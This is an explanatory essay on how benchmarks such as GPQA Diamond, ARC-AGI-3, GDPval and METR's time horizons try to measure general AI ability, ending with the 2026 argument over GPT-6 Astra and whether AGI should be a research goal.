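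Companies instead gave the questions to models and reported the share they got right. By 2025 this was the second most popular benchmark in release announcements, where companies usually cited it as evidence of reasoning or general knowledge. Baack and colleagues add that a high score is also a hint that a model has become too capable for humans to supervise. That would be a poor inference, because experts wrote the answers and can still check them.

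It is reasonable to use the questions as a science exam, but their creators chose them for being hard to look up and had no reason to cover law, history or planning a week's work. A score of 95% is good evidence that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology. Claiming that the score measures general intelligence requires further evidence.

### Five popular tests of general knowledge

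GPQA Diamond is one of five tests of general knowledge that Baack and colleagues examined closely. They chose the most popular tests, leaving out a translation of MMLU. The shares in the last column are sums of their subject figures.

| Test | Stated aim | Science, mathematics, engineering and computing |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Support research on supervising AI | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Test knowledge at the frontier of research | 82%, including medicine |
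| MMMU | Test college-level problems with images | 49% |
| MMLU-Pro | Add harder, "reasoning-focused" questions to MMLU | 48% |
| MMLU | Measure knowledge across many subjects | 33% |

Baack and colleagues conclude that all five benchmarks focus heavily on science and technical subjects. That is clearly true of the benchmarks in the top two rows, but it is an overstatement for MMLU, where two-thirds of the questions cover other subjects.

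Their criticism of the word "reasoning" is stronger. All five tests distinguish reasoning from knowledge, but none defines the difference. The MMLU-Pro paper calls for problems that need "deliberate reasoning" but doesn't explain the term. Baack and colleagues had to work out from an analysis of one model's mistakes that it means drawing logical inferences. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam rely on questions that people can't answer by searching. But a question can be unsearchable merely because the fact is obscure. For example, hardly anyone could look up the colour of a particular front door in 1974, and reasoning wouldn't help. A model's training data may also contain answers that a person would struggle to find.

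Two of the tests, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, explicitly aim to track progress towards the "Expert" level on Morris and colleagues' scale of AGI. But a fixed exam hardly tests the ability to learn new skills, which that scale treats as essential. Humanity's Last Exam warns that a high score alone would not indicate AGI.

Baack and colleagues suspect that some of these creators gave so little attention to validity partly because they aimed to measure AGI. They may be right, but test designers with more modest aims often neglect validity too.

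### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks from six leading research conferences in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers for relevant words and found 2,189 matches. A language model removed the clearly unsuitable ones, leaving 522. From these, 29 experts chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded what each claimed to measure and how.

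| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability under test | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of its kind | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition (0.782 × 0.522).

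Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition. AI companies advertised their scores on it more than on any other test in 2025. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with on paper, and a model that scores well may do worse on problems with awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues find GSM8K, a set of school word problems, generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but less so as a measure of logical reasoning.

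These percentages show only what the papers reported. A test can be good even if its paper never defends it, and an argument for validity can be wrong. The coding also involved judgment. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review leaves out tests that companies and foundations release without going through a conference, including several of the best-known tests in arguments about AGI.

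### Whether any test can stand for general ability

Better definitions and statistics would fix many of these faults, but Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that a dataset meant to represent general ability would still be arbitrary and incomplete, and that adding tasks wouldn't fix this. They compare such a dataset to the museum in the Sesame Street book that inspired their title. Grover visits the museum, which supposedly contains everything in the world, but its rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots) and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

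The evidence comes from two tests that researchers treated as milestones. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30 proposals and narrowed them down partly by licensing, file format and difficulty. They didn't start from a theory of what understanding language involves. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, which was built in another field for another purpose. 45% of ImageNet's images came from the United States and only about 1% from China. Yet in 2021 Microsoft called a model's success on SuperGLUE "an important milestone toward general AI".

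Nobody has a list of all the tasks that need general intelligence, so nobody can draw a fair sample of them for a benchmark. Every exam is a sample, but examiners for a driving test know roughly what driving consists of, so they can choose a few streets that represent it and judge how someone will drive elsewhere. Raji and colleagues set AGI aside and discuss general ability in vision or language. The difficulty is presumably worse for AGI, which covers both and much else.

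They also quote Kiri Wagstaff's objection to averaging scores on unrelated tasks: 80% accuracy might be fine for identifying irises, but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. They would rather reserve benchmarks for specific jobs and study broader ability through methods such as analysing a system's errors or removing one component at a time to see what it contributes.

Researchers and companies have kept trying to measure AGI anyway. Four approaches are prominent, and the museum objection weakens some more than others.

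### The remaining gap between people and AI

ARC Prize has the best answer to this question. The foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls the remaining difference the "residual gap". No finite test can show that a system can learn every human skill, but a single ordinary skill that it can't learn shows that it isn't fully general, even if that skill isn't representative. A reader of a July 2026 essay on the benchmark compared this to the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a test can refute a theory but never prove it.

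The approach also has some record of detecting real changes. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the first version stayed hard for language models through years of growth in their size, until developers taught them to reason at length before answering. Such models later became useful coding agents. This is evidence that the puzzles measured something important, although the foundation is assessing its own test.

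The main objection is that passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. If the designers can't find another task that AI can't do, the reason may be that AI is general, or that the designers have run out of ideas for that kind of task.

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to compare models with people more fully by counting moves. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra, run with OpenAI's preferred settings, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even after the models could finish the games. Counting moves therefore seems to add less information about the best models than the designers had hoped.

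Counting moves also measures only one kind of efficiency. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $342 each. The foundation paid its human players roughly $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed, so Astra was at least 19 times as expensive as a person. The foundation says most of the human fee paid for people's time, and that the electricity equivalent of the brain's energy would cost a fraction of a cent. Neither comparison includes what the model learned in training. A definition of AGI that requires a system to learn "as efficiently as a human" needs to specify which resources count, such as moves, money or energy.

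ARC-AGI is the most widely adopted of the tests presented as measures of AGI. Four leading developers included it in their model cards in 2025, and the US government's testing centre used it once before dropping it.

### Batteries of cognitive abilities

Another approach starts from a list of human abilities and tests each one. It answers Raji and colleagues' complaint about arbitrary rooms, because psychologists have spent a century working out how mental abilities group together. The list also exposes weaknesses that a single score would hide. These are the points that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, out of 10 for each ability:

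| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The totals depend on a decision to let strong abilities make up for weak ones. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and varies how far one ability can compensate for another. This is possible with a generalised mean. With each ability *x* written as a fraction:

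score = (average of *x*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the score is the ordinary average, which is 57% for GPT-5. When *p* is 0.5, weak abilities count for more, and GPT-5 scores 49% and GPT-4 15%. As *p* approaches 0, both scores fall to zero because each model has at least one ability at zero. The choice of *p* greatly affects how close a model seems to AGI, but it doesn't affect what counts as AGI, since a perfect score is 100% for any *p*.

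The framework that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026 gives a system a separate score for each of ten faculties, with no total. Eight are basic (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions), and two combine the basic ones (problem solving and social cognition). For each faculty, testers would give the same private tasks to the system and a large sample of adults, then calculate the percentage of adults the system beats.

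If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all of them. The faculties are correlated in people, so the true share is higher, but a typical adult would still fail to beat the median on at least one.

Burnell and colleagues criticise the tests by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust human comparisons. Their own DeepMind list of ten faculties also differs from Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, whereas Burnell and colleagues leave it out because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Only the DeepMind list treats attention and metacognition (knowing what one knows) as separate faculties.

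The deeper objection is that both lists describe people. Psychologists found the groupings by testing many people and seeing which scores rose and fell together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this literature, in which "general intelligence" already has a technical meaning. But groupings found in people may not fit machines. A person who can repeat a long list of digits probably has good working memory in other settings too. A language model can read the whole list again, so the same score might be a poor guide to how it performs on other tasks. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may not matter for AI, and that AI may have abilities people lack. Researchers can test many models to see whether the same groupings appear.

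So far, the users are mainly researchers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), for example, reduces the ten abilities from Hendrycks and colleagues to two dimensions for a mathematical model. Google DeepMind's framework can't become a standard test yet because many of the tests it needs don't exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they announced a Kaggle hackathon to help fill them.

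### Economically valuable work

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of work, and its GDPval benchmark, released in 2025, tests work more directly than an exam does. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal document or preparing a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judged the model's work to be at least as good as the person's.

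This has an advantage over puzzles. If an accountant prefers the model's accounts to a colleague's, an employer can see why that matters without a theory of intelligence. The test also includes a human baseline.

But a job involves more than well-described assignments. An accountant has to notice that a figure looks wrong, ask the client about it and remember the answer next year. GDPval gives the model the assignment and the files, so a high score is weak evidence of the high autonomy that OpenAI's definition requires. The benchmark also covers work on a computer and leaves out most manual work. If computer-based jobs accounted for 40% of all wages, a model that beat every professional on GDPval would still not outperform people at "most economically valuable work".

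OpenAI has used GDPval in its own launches, and Anthropic cited Artificial Analysis's version of the test, which uses an AI judge, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But OpenAI's Astra announcement included no GDPval score, as EconoTimes (2026) points out in an article on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results. The announcement did include a 72.6% score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the start of an "AGI era". OpenAI thus highlighted a test built around ARC Prize's definition of AGI and left out GDPval, the test closest to its own definition.

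### The length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting an S-shaped curve, which can take this form for a task of length *t* and a time horizon of *h*:

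chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The exponent *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 10% of six-hour tasks. Then *β* is about 1.23, and the model's time horizon is one hour at 50% success but about 19 minutes at 80% success.

METR found that the time horizon of AI models, the length of the tasks they can complete, had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Unlike a percentage, this measure has no maximum, so testers can keep using it as long as they can find longer tasks. It is also easy to understand, since a manager who would trust an assistant with a day's work but not a month's already has a rough idea of what it means.

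The main objection is that time is only a rough measure of difficulty. Adding up 10,000 receipts takes a person days and a computer almost no time, while a model may fail at a short, delicate conversation with an upset customer. METR's tasks are mostly about software and have clear criteria for success, so the horizon could be much shorter for messier work. Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because timing a month-long project means paying at least one skilled person, and preferably several, for a month.

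METR presents the horizon as a measure of autonomy and doesn't set a length that would count as AGI. The measure has most influenced forecasters and people who assess risk. OpenAI included METR's estimate in the system card for GPT-5, and the British AI Security Institute has tracked the length of hacking tasks that models can complete.

### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026 it was still easy to point to a gap between models and people. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto wondered how a model that could refute a conjecture by Paul Erdős could score only 7.8% on simple games, and argued that there would be no AGI until models had saturated every version of ARC-AGI. He overstated the contrast when he claimed that people reliably score above 90%, since players finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games. The harness also accounted for part of the gap. Even so, 7.8% was a poor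 result. Alberto expected models to saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued.

They did so under providers' own settings within two months. Alberto had also hoped that AI might soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous math problems. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI had published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

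People still disagreed about AGI. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, describes an exchange on 6 September. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester agrees that Huang's post was closer to marketing than measurement. But it also criticises Marcus, who had helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, for using ten requirements from a bet instead. Forrester thinks several of these describe superintelligence.

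ARC Prize also declined to call Astra an AGI, but the charge of moving the goalposts is weaker here because it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The foundation acknowledges that the test's games, which are small and have fixed rules and definite endings, differ from the real world. It also expects a future AGI to solve them with ARC Prize's Standard harness, under which Astra scored 62.7%.

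The mathematical results are impressive, but they don't settle the matter either. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in the spring that models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and a reliable way to check their answers. Models have both in mathematics, so their success there is what we would expect if the paper is right. It doesn't show how well they would manage a hospital ward, where nobody can quickly check whether a decision was right. But the paper also considered machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" to be well out of reach, and that judgment now looks less secure.

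The tests can still measure narrower abilities. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the people who tried them. A model with that result could still score low on long-term memory, since ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model remembers a game the next day. It could also get almost any result on GDPval.

The events of 2026 undermine AGI as a yes-or-no concept more. Each definition can support a reasonable test, but people switch between definitions when they discuss the results, and some give none. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends judging each claim by an explicit definition. By that standard, Huang's claim can't be tested. Readers can also check whether sceptics published their criterion before the result came in. If they did, a seemingly new demand may be part of the original argument, but readers have good reason to be suspicious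 of one that appears only after a model has passed the old test.

### Whether AGI should be a goal

Some researchers think the field should stop aiming for AGI. In *Stop treating AGI as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement. People who want different things can all say they are working towards AGI, which lets them avoid deciding what the technology should do and for whom. The paper calls for more specific and more varied goals, and for a larger role for other disciplines and communities in choosing them.

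Fei-Fei Li described large-scale object recognition as computer vision's "north star". Anyone could see whether a system had named an object correctly, but researchers have no such check for whether a system is AGI.

Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, regard general intelligence as a milestone with major consequences, and argue that policymakers can't prepare for it without a way to measure progress. That is a good reason to measure broad ability, particularly while leading companies are trying to build it, but a weaker reason to reduce the results to a verdict on AGI. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know how well a model can hack, and one worried about unemployment needs to know which jobs it can do. Both can get better answers from tests of those specific abilities, whether or not anyone agrees that the model is an AGI.
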